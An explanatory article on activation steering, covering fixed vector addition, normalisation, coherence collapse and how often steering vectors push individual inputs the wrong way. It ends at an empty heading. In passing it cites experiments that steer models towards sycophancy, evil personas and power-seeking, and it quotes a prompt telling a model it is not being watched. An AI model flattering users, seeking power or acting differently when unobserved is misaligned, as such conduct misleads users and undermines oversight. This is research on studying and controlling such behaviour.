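# Steering language models by adding a fixed multiple of a feature: its limits and the alternatives

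## What does it mean to steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Someone picks a concept, such as politeness, refusal or the Golden Gate Bridge, finds a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to it, and shifts the activations along that direction. The simplest version adds the same vector at the same strength every time. Prompting can produce similar changes by altering the input text, and fine-tuning can do so by retraining the weights, but steering leaves both the text and the weights unchanged.

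### Activations, directions and projections

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example that "cat" might be token 1777, which has its own list. That list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

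Each layer takes the current list as input, computes something from it and from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the result to the current list rather than replacing it. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes this as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts over. The running total for one token at one layer is an *activation*, written h.

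A list of 4,096 numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Vectors can be added and subtracted, and sometimes the result is meaningful. In Lee's example, the vector for Paris, minus the one for France, plus the one for Italy, gives the vector for Rome. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that a model represents a concept, or *feature*, as a direction, and that how far an activation extends in that direction corresponds to how strongly the feature is present.

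Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis (some features work roughly like this) from a strong one (nearly all do), and judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Part of the evidence comes from small networks in which moving further along one axis led to a different class of thing rather than more of the same. Steering can still work if the strong version is false, because it only needs the hypothesis to hold for the feature being steered, over the range of multiples added.

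"How far an activation extends" has an exact meaning. Let v be an arrow of length 1 in the feature's direction. The *projection* of h on v is their dot product (multiply matching entries, then sum):

p = h · v

Any activation then splits into a part along v and a remainder r at right angles to it:

h = p·v + r

A large positive p means that h points strongly in the feature's direction, and a negative p means that it points away.

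### Two ways to get the vector

The usual recipe is a difference in means. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still calls it the standard one. Braun's thesis has a clear example, for the trait of preferring small rewards now to large ones later. A multiple-choice question offers 10 dollars today or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, and the other copy ends with the letter of the patient one. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter, and subtracts. Braun repeats this for 250 questions and averages:

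s = average over all pairs of [ h(question + answer with the trait) − h(question + answer without it) ]

v = s / (length of s)

With paired data, s is the same thing as the mean activation with the trait minus the mean activation without it, hence the name.

The averaging matters because the two prompts in any single pair also differ in their final letter, A or B. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activations always separate by letter, whatever the trait. If the impatient answer is A in about half the questions and B in the rest, averaging cancels most of the letter's contribution, hopefully leaving a direction for impatience.

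Another way to get a direction from labelled examples is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and steer along the direction it uses to separate the two classes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with the difference in means by steering the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. The model's score, which combines truthfulness with informativeness, was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference in means. A random direction gave 31.2%, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the gains.

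A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without any labelled pairs. It is a second network, trained to take a model's activations apart into many features and put them back together. For each feature i it computes a value from the activation, and it then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

f_i = max(0, e_i · h + c_i)

h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + f_3·d_3 + …

Here e_i and c_i are the encoder's learned weights and offset for feature i, d_i is its decoder vector, and b is a constant. Training penalises bad reconstructions and also penalises large feature values, which pushes most of the values to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Their largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The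 steering vector for a feature is its decoder vector, scaled to length 1:

v = d_i / (length of d_i)

The feature value f_i and the projection p are different numbers, because the encoder uses its own weights e_i to compute f_i, and because only p can be negative.

With a difference in means, the researcher starts from a concept and collects examples of it. An SAE produces the directions first, and someone then has to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in a few case studies, subtracting activations for the same handful of examples that they had used to find the SAE feature. In most cases the resulting vector failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the SAE feature succeeded. The result is fair for a handful of examples, and they limited their claim to that setting, but it is weak evidence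 about a vector averaged over hundreds of pairs.

### Fixed addition

Given v, the simplest edit is

h → h + a·v

where a is the steering strength. A negative a pushes away from the feature. Since v has length 1, the projection goes from p to p + a, and the remainder r stays exactly as it was.

(Published strengths are hard to compare, because few papers scale v to length 1. Panickssery and colleagues keep the mean difference at its natural length and multiply it by numbers such as 1 or 2. Li and colleagues count in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. A strength of 5 in one paper says little about a strength of 5 in another.)

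Once someone has chosen a and v, steering adds the same vector for every input and at every token. The vector also stays the same whatever the activation h already contains, so an h that lies far along v moves by just as much as one that points the other way. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this last property among the method's major limitations, because the resulting behaviour depends on the starting activation as well as on a.

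As an example with invented numbers, suppose v represents politeness and tokens A, B and C each have an activation of length 20, with projections on v of −4, 2 and 10. To make the model more polite, someone adds 6 to each projection.

| Token | Length of h before | Projection before | Projection after adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 16 |

Token A used to point away from politeness and now points slightly towards it. Token B ends up nearly where C began, and C, which was already polite, is now more so. The gap between A and C is still 14, because fixed addition shifts every token by the same amount. Even for C, most of the original arrow points in other directions. This remainder, r, has a length of about 17.3, and the edit doesn't change it.

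Fixed addition is also the same thing as a permanent change to one of the model's weights. The last step inside a layer, before its result joins the residual stream, is typically a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector called the bias: W·z + b, where z is the input to that step. Adding a·v to the result gives

W·z + b + a·v = W·z + (b + a·v)

So an engineer can replace the layer's bias b with b + a·v in the model file and remove the steering code. (If the layer has no bias, b is zero and the edit creates one.) Li and colleagues did this with a method that adds vectors inside selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. These additions sum to one constant vector per layer, and they released a Llama 2 7B with the constants in its biases. The edited model matches the steered one exactly only if the steering applies to every token. A method that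 steers the reply but not the prompt needs a way to switch the addition on and off.

Unlike this edit, ordinary fine-tuning can add a different vector to the output at each token. It changes the matrix W to W + ΔW, which adds ΔW·z, and the input z varies from token to token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) draws the same contrast for transformers that generate images.

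A constant shift can have a large effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train a single added vector per layer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8%, against 78.9% for full fine-tuning, though some of that gain presumably came from learning the answer format, since the training rewarded only answers inside a particular box marker. Where the vectors fell short, LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning whose contribution varies with the token, usually closed most of the gap. These vectors were optimised for the task at every layer, so they show the best a constant shift can do, and a difference in means at one layer is a much cruder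 method.

Fixed addition also requires almost no extra computation. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, put the increase at about 0.0002% for a typical 7-billion-parameter model. But Wu also pointed out that a short steering prompt adds very little computation, so low overhead alone is a poor argument for steering.

### Where the method came from

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) revisits work from 2019 on recurrent networks, the dominant kind of language model before transformers. That work added one bias vector at every time step and searched for the vector that would make a frozen model produce a given sentence. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) applied the idea to transformers and coined the term "steering vector". Each vector was still specific to one sentence and had to be found by optimisation.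 However, subtracting the average vector for negative Yelp reviews from the average for positive ones gave a direction for sentiment. Adding this direction at strengths of 0.5 and 1 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while a strength of 1.5 changed the sentence to say they were very tasty. Subtracting it at a high enough strength turned praise for a dish into "taste is bitter taste is bitter", an early sign that too much steering damages coherence.

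In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors without optimisation. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the difference, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added, GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering. The researchers called the method activation addition and described its vectors as "virtual bias terms", but they added them at only some token positions, so this was not yet fixed addition in the strict sense.

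Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Panickssery and colleagues in December 2023, used hundreds of contrasting pairs instead of one and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. When a test prompt proposed eating only dessert for all meals, the model called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, but declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted. The multiple-choice results for the 13-billion-parameter model were more uneven. Adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and modification by humans) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, which was the opposite of the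 intended effect.

In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up. When asked how to spend 10 dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic clamped the feature, meaning it held the feature at a set value. Lee's account is close, but it describes Anthropic as adding the bridge vector to the representation of every word.

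Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, tested 29 features from the same model, with mixed results. It describes its method as adding a constant in the direction of the feature, and it applied this to both the user's question and the reply, though it suggests that steering only the reply might be cleaner. It also warns that additive steering may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective, and it names three alternatives that it did not test. Multiplicative steering rescales a feature that is already active, so a token without the feature is unchanged. Projective steering zeroes out the feature's direction. In both, the size of the edit depends on what the activation already contains. Conditional steering changes one feature only when another is active, so it leaves some tokens unchanged.

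## Why does the same addition act differently on different inputs?

In the politeness example, tokens A, B and C started at projections of −4, 2 and 10, and steering added 6 to each. Suppose the right projection for a polite reply is 8. Then adding 6 was right only for B. The right addition was 12 for A and −2 for C, which started above the target.

The same addition can change behaviour by different amounts on different inputs because the rest of the model doesn't respond in proportion to the projection. Later layers rescale every activation before using it, then pass it through nonlinear functions that can damp or magnify a change.

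### How normalisation changes the push

Each layer works on a rescaled copy of the activation. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use a version of this step called RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

RMSNorm(h) = g × √d × h / (length of h)

Here d is the number of entries in h, and g is a learned list of factors, one per entry. Leaving g aside, the result has length √d whatever went in, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 numbers per token. (LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the average of the entries.)

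Since every activation comes out at the same length, a later layer can only pick up the share of it that lies along v:

share = p / (length of h)

Adding a·v changes both parts of this fraction. The projection becomes p + a, and the length becomes √(|r|² + (p + a)²), where |r| is the length of the remainder. For the three tokens and a push of 6, this gives:

| Token | Length before | Length after | Share before | Share after | Rest of the activation, after rescaling |
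|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19.7 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 2% larger |
| B | 20 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 7% smaller |
| C | 20 | 23.6 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 15% smaller |

The same push therefore affects the three tokens differently. Token A gains 0.30 in share and loses nothing, because the push first cancels its negative projection and leaves the activation slightly shorter. Token C, which needed the push least, gains only 0.18 and loses the most, because everything in its activation other than politeness (the topic, the grammar, the facts) shrinks by 15% relative to what later layers normally receive.

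For a small push, the change in share is roughly

a × (1 − share²) / (length of h)

*Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the general result that normalisation removes the part of the added vector that lies along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's length. The starting length therefore matters as much as the starting share. If two more tokens both start with a share of 0.10, but one has length 100 and the other has length 5, adding 6 raises the share to 0.16 for the long one and 0.79 for the short one.

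*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so one fixed strength would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Its experiments instead set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that lengths within a layer are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, except at the first token of the prompt, but vary much more in Gemma. In those Llama and Qwen layers, differences in the effect of steering between tokens should therefore come mainly from the feature's starting share.

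The same study supports treating the share as the quantity that matters. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, a linear probe did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while a probe that received only the length did little better than chance. Aparin and Gaintseva also tried shrinking each steered activation back to its old length, and the results barely changed. That is what one would expect if the next layer rescales it anyway. (Some edits preserve length by design, and a later section covers them.)

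Normalisation can also weaken the effect of a trained vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. Adding the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's normalisation step, rather than before it, closed the gap.

An activation's length still has some effect, because each layer normalises only its own copy. The activation in the residual stream keeps its full length, so if steering makes it longer, the results that later layers add will change its direction less.

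### How later layers respond

After normalisation, the activation goes through attention and then a feed-forward network, both nonlinear. One can approximate a layer's response as proportional to the size of the addition, but *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the error of this approximation grows with the square of that size, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the error.

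Small changes to an activation often have very little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the last token's activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. In six models it moved little for small rotations and then more steeply for larger ones, a pattern called an activation plateau. Directions for concepts such as wealth or gender left the plateau at smaller rotations than mixtures of two such directions. The difference was small. By their fitted exponent of about 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a rotation only about 5% larger. They also used five-token prompts and one early layer, conditions quite different from ordinary steering.

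The effect of an addition may also depend on where the input's activation starts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions of activation space within which the model's outputs are very similar. The same addition could change the output for an input near the edge of such a region but have little or no effect for one in the middle.

Later layers can also counteract the addition. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers added SAE directions at every generated token. Weak steering did little and strong steering produced incoherent text, but at intermediate strengths the model sometimes corrected itself partway through a reply, with the steering still on. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal steering through three models and found that about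 a tenth of the connections between components carried most of the effect. Steering mainly changed the content that attention copies from token to token, and had little effect on which tokens attention copies from.

At very high strengths the differences between inputs vanish, along with most of the inputs' influence. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the scores that a steered transformer gives to each possible next token as

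scores = W · Norm(h + a·v + R(a))

where W is the model's output matrix and R(a) collects everything that later layers add or change in response to the steering. Since those layers only ever receive normalised activations, R(a) stays bounded while a·v keeps growing. In the limit the scores become W · Norm(v), which contains nothing about the prompt. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the likeliest next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". With a vector for maths they included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

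Steering strengths used in practice can be closer to this regime than those in the running example. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. For tokens A, B and C, matching the activation's length means a push of 20, which takes their shares to 0.63, 0.74 and 0.87. A push of 600 would take all three above 0.999.

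Between no effect and total takeover, the probability of any particular word can rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for most tokens in a simplified model and saw the same bump in real ones. As steering strengthens, a mildly relevant word becomes likelier, until a more extreme word displaces it. The strength at which a word peaks depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. (The proof treats each concept as a separate set of words and leaves out normalisation, so it explains the shape better than it predicts the numbers.)

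### Preference and utility

Steering can fail because the trait doesn't appear, or because the trait appears in text that no longer makes sense. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure these separately. For each query they take a pair of written answers, one with the trait and one without, and compute the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model assigns to them. From these they calculate two log-odds:

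preference = log( P₊ / P₋ )

utility = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

Preference is positive when the model favours the answer with the trait. Utility is high when the model puts a lot of probability on the two answers together, whichever it favours. Some invented numbers show how the two can separate:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
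| Moderate | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Strong | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.20 | −4.60 |

Moderate steering reverses the preference without side effects. Strong steering increases the new preference slightly more but makes both answers unlikely, presumably because the model now assigns its probability to something else.

The measure is weakest at that last step. The formulas assume that an answer's probability is the product of two independent factors, one for the trait and one for doing the task competently, and that the two written answers together capture all of the competence. But a real question has many good answers, so if steering shifts the model towards a different but sensible wording, utility falls just as it would if the text had turned to nonsense.

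Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility while varying the steering strength in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, using tests of psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Preference typically grew linearly while the strength was small, then bent, then flattened out. Utility peaked near zero strength, declined on both sides and eventually levelled off. LoRA and direct changes to the weights produced similar curves, so the pattern isn't limited to adding a vector.

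Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached a similar result about quality from theory. For a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they proved that a small push raises the average prediction error on those data by about

½ · V · a²

where V depends on how much the likely next words differ in their association with the trait, averaged over contexts. V is never negative, so steering in either direction makes predictions worse. The cost also varies by context. If every plausible next word is equally polite, a push towards politeness barely disturbs the prediction, whereas it distorts the odds when polite and rude words compete. The same U shape appeared in real models on a million tokens of web text.

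In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, however, a small amount of steering raised utility slightly. The two findings are compatible because training minimises error on the training data as a whole, which doesn't guarantee that zero steering is exactly optimal for a few hundred chosen question-and-answer pairs.

### The typical-region hypothesis

The preference and utility curves measure the quantities just defined, but Xu and colleagues' explanation for them relies on assumptions. They assume that ordinary inputs produce activations in or near a limited part of activation space, the typical region. They also assume that stronger steering moves activations further from this region on average, that later layers decode activations less reliably the further away they are, and that this accounts for most of the lost quality.

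To turn this into equations, they introduce a decay factor D, which is highest where the line of steered activations passes closest to the typical region:

D(a) = [ 1 + (a − m)² / w ]^(−k)

preference = (c₁·a + c₂) · D(a) + c₃

utility = c₄ · D(a) + c₅

m, w and k set the position, width and steepness of the decay, with separate values for positive and negative strengths. Preference grows with a until D reduces it. If we also assume that the steering vector has no component in the direction of competence, utility depends only on D.

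These equations fit the measured curves very well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average). But the equation for a preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and the curves are smooth. The fit also uses no measured distance from the typical region, since D comes from the same curves it is supposed to explain.

There is also a rival explanation with the same mathematical form. The share from the politeness example can be rewritten as

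share along v = ( (a + p) / |r| ) · [ 1 + (a + p)² / |r|² ]^(−½)

This is Xu and colleagues' preference equation, with m = −p, w = |r|² and k = ½. The square bracket with its exponent is the share left for the remainder, and it is their utility equation. If preference followed the share along v and utility followed the share left for the remainder, length normalisation alone would produce a preference curve that starts straight, then bends and flattens, and a utility curve that peaks and declines. A good fit therefore can't show that leaving a typical region caused the damage, though such a region may well exist.

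The curves fit the data well but predict results on new inputs less reliably. When Xu and colleagues fitted them on training examples and applied them to held-out ones, the utility curves usually transferred well, but the preference curves did so less reliably. For difference-in-means vectors in Gemma, R² for preference was 0.99 on power-seeking, 0.75 on AxBench and −0.14 on psychopathy, where a flat line would have done better. Some curves for direct weight changes did far worse, with one R² of −12. Some of this may be noise, as the AxBench test sets had only eight examples per concept. It may also be because the effect depends on the starting activation. The constant c₂ represents where an input already lies along the preference direction, and a new set of inputs can start somewhere else.

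Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from moving steered activations back towards the typical region. Luo and colleagues trained a second network on a billion ordinary activations until it could generate realistic new ones. They then steered Llama 8B, added random noise to each steered activation and used the second network to remove the noise, which pulls the activation back. With 500 randomly chosen SAE directions, this gave more fluent text at the same concept strength, so the correction was not just weakening the steering. But the correction changes many properties of an activation at once, including its length, so the experiment doesn't show which departure from normal had made the text less fluent.

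*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides further evidence. In its experiments, moving activations in a straight line led to outputs far from the model's natural ones, while moving them along the curve where ordinary activations lie kept the outputs close to natural.

The residual stream mixes the output of every earlier layer, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Steering at the Source* that adding a vector there amplifies noise unrelated to the trait. Steering only three attention heads did less damage to coherence in their tests. That result supports their advice about where to steer, but it doesn't rule out the typical-region account, since a more targeted edit may also leave the activation closer to normal.

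### How coherence collapses

Increasing the steering strength usually stops adding benefit before it stops adding damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered models to be less toxic, more fearful or sadder, and each intended effect levelled off while repetition and perplexity (how improbable the text is to a language model) rose sharply.

Coherence can drop steeply as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts and had another model score each response for coherence from 0 to 100. All 313 responses scored above 50 at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. The average score fell from 94 to 26 to 4. They added a vector at each of the first 16 layers, so the effects accumulated, and responses might stay coherent at higher strengths if only one layer were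 steered. They also caution that the figures don't establish a universal best strength.

The effect of steering depends on whether a feature is added or subtracted, as well as on the strength. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous. Coherence fell earlier and faster when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed one. This fits the typical-region hypothesis, because an extreme persona is further from the model's ordinary output than a neutral one. Geometry may also contribute. When an activation has a positive projection on the persona's direction, subtracting that direction shortens the activation before lengthening it, as adding did for token A.

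Standard benchmarks can miss the collapse entirely. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's free text was incoherent. A multiple-choice question typically needs only one token from the model, whereas in a long reply each bad token becomes part of the input for the next.

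## How often does fixed addition fail on individual inputs?

Early papers on steering mostly reported how far a vector shifted a model's answers on average over a test set. This average can rise even when many individual answers move the wrong way. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) was the first paper to report the effect on each input. On several of its 40 datasets, steering shifted the model's answers away from the intended behaviour for nearly half of the inputs.

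### Measuring the effect on one input

Each dataset covers one behaviour, and each question offers two answers, one with the trait and one without. Tan and colleagues measured which way the model leaned by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For one-token answers, the difference between the two answers' logits equals the log-odds that the previous section called preference. At a difference of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at 2 the answer with the trait is about seven times as likely.

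For each dataset they computed the difference in means s and, without rescaling it, added k·s for seven multipliers k from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined *steerability* as the slope of the best-fit line of the logit difference against k. If the slope for an input is negative, steering moves the model away from the trait, and the input is *anti-steerable*.

Some invented numbers for five inputs show how an average can hide this:

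| Input | Logit difference at k = −1 | At k = 0 | At k = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

On average, the vector turns a slight tendency against the trait into a tendency towards it, but it moves two of the five inputs away from the trait. The average slope is positive only because inputs 1 to 3 respond so strongly.

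An input is anti-steerable if adding the vector makes the model favour the trait less, even if the model still favours it overall. Input 4, for example, still favours the trait at k = 1, but by less than before. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of the inputs each way by chance, so an anti-steerable share of 50% suggests that the vector is useless. A vector that reliably produced the opposite behaviour would have a share near 100%.

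### Answer letters, and Yes or No

Tan and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They added the vector at one middle layer and only at the last token, where the model produces its answer, so their edit was slightly narrower than fixed addition.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset and included negative values. In one corrigibility dataset, most inputs clustered around a single high value. In the dataset on preferring small immediate rewards, the inputs formed two separate clusters. In some datasets with two clusters, one was below zero, which small random variation wouldn't produce. Other behaviours barely responded to steering. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the reason, because a new search over all layers for the worst datasets nearly always picked the same layer.

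Different starting projections alone can't explain movement in the wrong direction, because adding s raises every input's projection on v. For a small push, the change in an input's logit difference is roughly

k × (g · s)

where g is the direction in activation space along which that input's logit difference rises fastest. The vector s is the same for every input but g is not, and on an anti-steerable input g · s is negative.

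The value of g depends partly on which answer has the trait. Suppose adding s raises the logit difference by 0.5 because of the trait, but also shifts the model towards "Yes" by 1.5. The total change is then 2 on questions where "Yes" is the answer with the trait, and −1 where "No" is. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the average change is still 0.5, but the inputs form two clusters and half of them are anti-steerable.

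Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. Steering generally worked better when the answer with the trait was "Yes", though the size of the gap depended on the dataset. There was no such overall trend for A and B, but in individual datasets steering worked better for one letter or the other. These biases appeared even though they had balanced the letters and the Yes and No answers before computing the vectors, so the usual precaution isn't enough. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for certain letters wouldn't help either, because that changes the logit difference before steering, not how much steering changes it. In some datasets these biases accounted for much of the variation between inputs, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

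### Changed prompts

People often use a vector with prompts that differ from those used to create it. To test this case, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans". They added it either as a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) or before the user's question.

Vectors that worked under the original prompts mostly still worked after the prompts changed. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means an identical ordering. Steerability was lower on average after the change, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts where the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour that it doesn't normally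 show.

Steering can become even less effective when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors extracted from prompts that asked for a particular style. When the same vectors steered a model summarising text or writing emails, the style traits appeared significantly less.

### Seven ways to build the vector

The training prompts might be the problem. A question with a letter at the end is a thin example of a behaviour, and a richer prompt might give a better vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They varied three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using any one, two or all three gives seven prompt types.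 (With none of them, the two prompts in a pair would be identical.)

For each dataset and prompt type they computed a vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others at a multiplier of 1. They counted an input as anti-steerable if steering lowered its logit difference at all. Every prompt type raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, with shares from 3% to 50% on individual datasets. Braun's thesis, which extends the paper, breaks the shares down further:

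| Datasets | Anti-steerable inputs, depending on prompt type |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 29% to 43% |
| Six most steerable | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable | around 50% |

Even for the behaviours where steering worked best, it pushed at least one input in eleven the wrong way. For the six worst behaviours, it did no better than chance, and with some prompt types the average effect was negative.

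The seven prompt types produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Yet a dataset that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others. Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix it.

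For individual inputs, however, correlations between prompt types were much more mixed, and vectors built from the five examples alone often correlated negatively with the others. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the input. Two vectors for the same behaviour may fail at similar rates but on different questions.

### Two geometric predictors

Braun and colleagues then looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will steer well. For each training question i, let Δᵢ be the activation difference that goes into the average s. The first predictor, directional agreement, measures how closely these differences line up with s:

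agreement = average over i of (Δᵢ · s) / (|Δᵢ| × |s|)

Each term is the cosine similarity between one difference and the vector. The second predictor measures how well the two classes of activation separate along v. Project every training activation on v, then take the gap between the two class means relative to the spread within the classes:

d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / √( ½ × (variance with trait + variance without) )

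If the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of both predictors were associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Agreement among the differences Δᵢ might matter because s is their average. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero, so the more the differences disagree, the shorter s becomes. Braun found that a typical Δᵢ was about twice as long as s in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Because the lengths within a dataset varied fairly little, the average cosine between Δᵢ and s is roughly |s| divided by the typical length of Δᵢ. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than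 0.25 for the least steerable, or angles of about 60° and more than 75°.

The average is also the best constant vector for this job, measured by total squared distance to the Δᵢ. With those ratios, it still leaves about 75% of their squared length unexplained in the best datasets and about 94% or more in the worst. If the change that turns one answer into the other really differs this much from question to question, adding any constant vector will be wrong for many of them. Braun argues that fixed addition is too simple a function for such behaviours. Variation in the lengths of the Δᵢ seems to be less of a problem, because their relative spread was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets.

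This diagnosis is plausible, but the geometry doesn't prove it. Every Δᵢ also contains the difference between the two answer tokens, which cancels only in the average. That difference lowers the agreement among the Δᵢ even if the trait has a perfectly consistent direction.

The prompt experiment raises a further difficulty. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, yet the resulting vectors were no more reliable. Agreement may therefore be a symptom of a steerable behaviour without being a cause. (A shared instruction presumably adds a similar difference to every pair, whether or not it captures the behaviour.)

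Braun also used trained classifiers to find other directions, along which the activations for even the less steerable behaviours separated with little overlap. This result means little because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, however they are labelled.

### Do the predictors hold on newer models?

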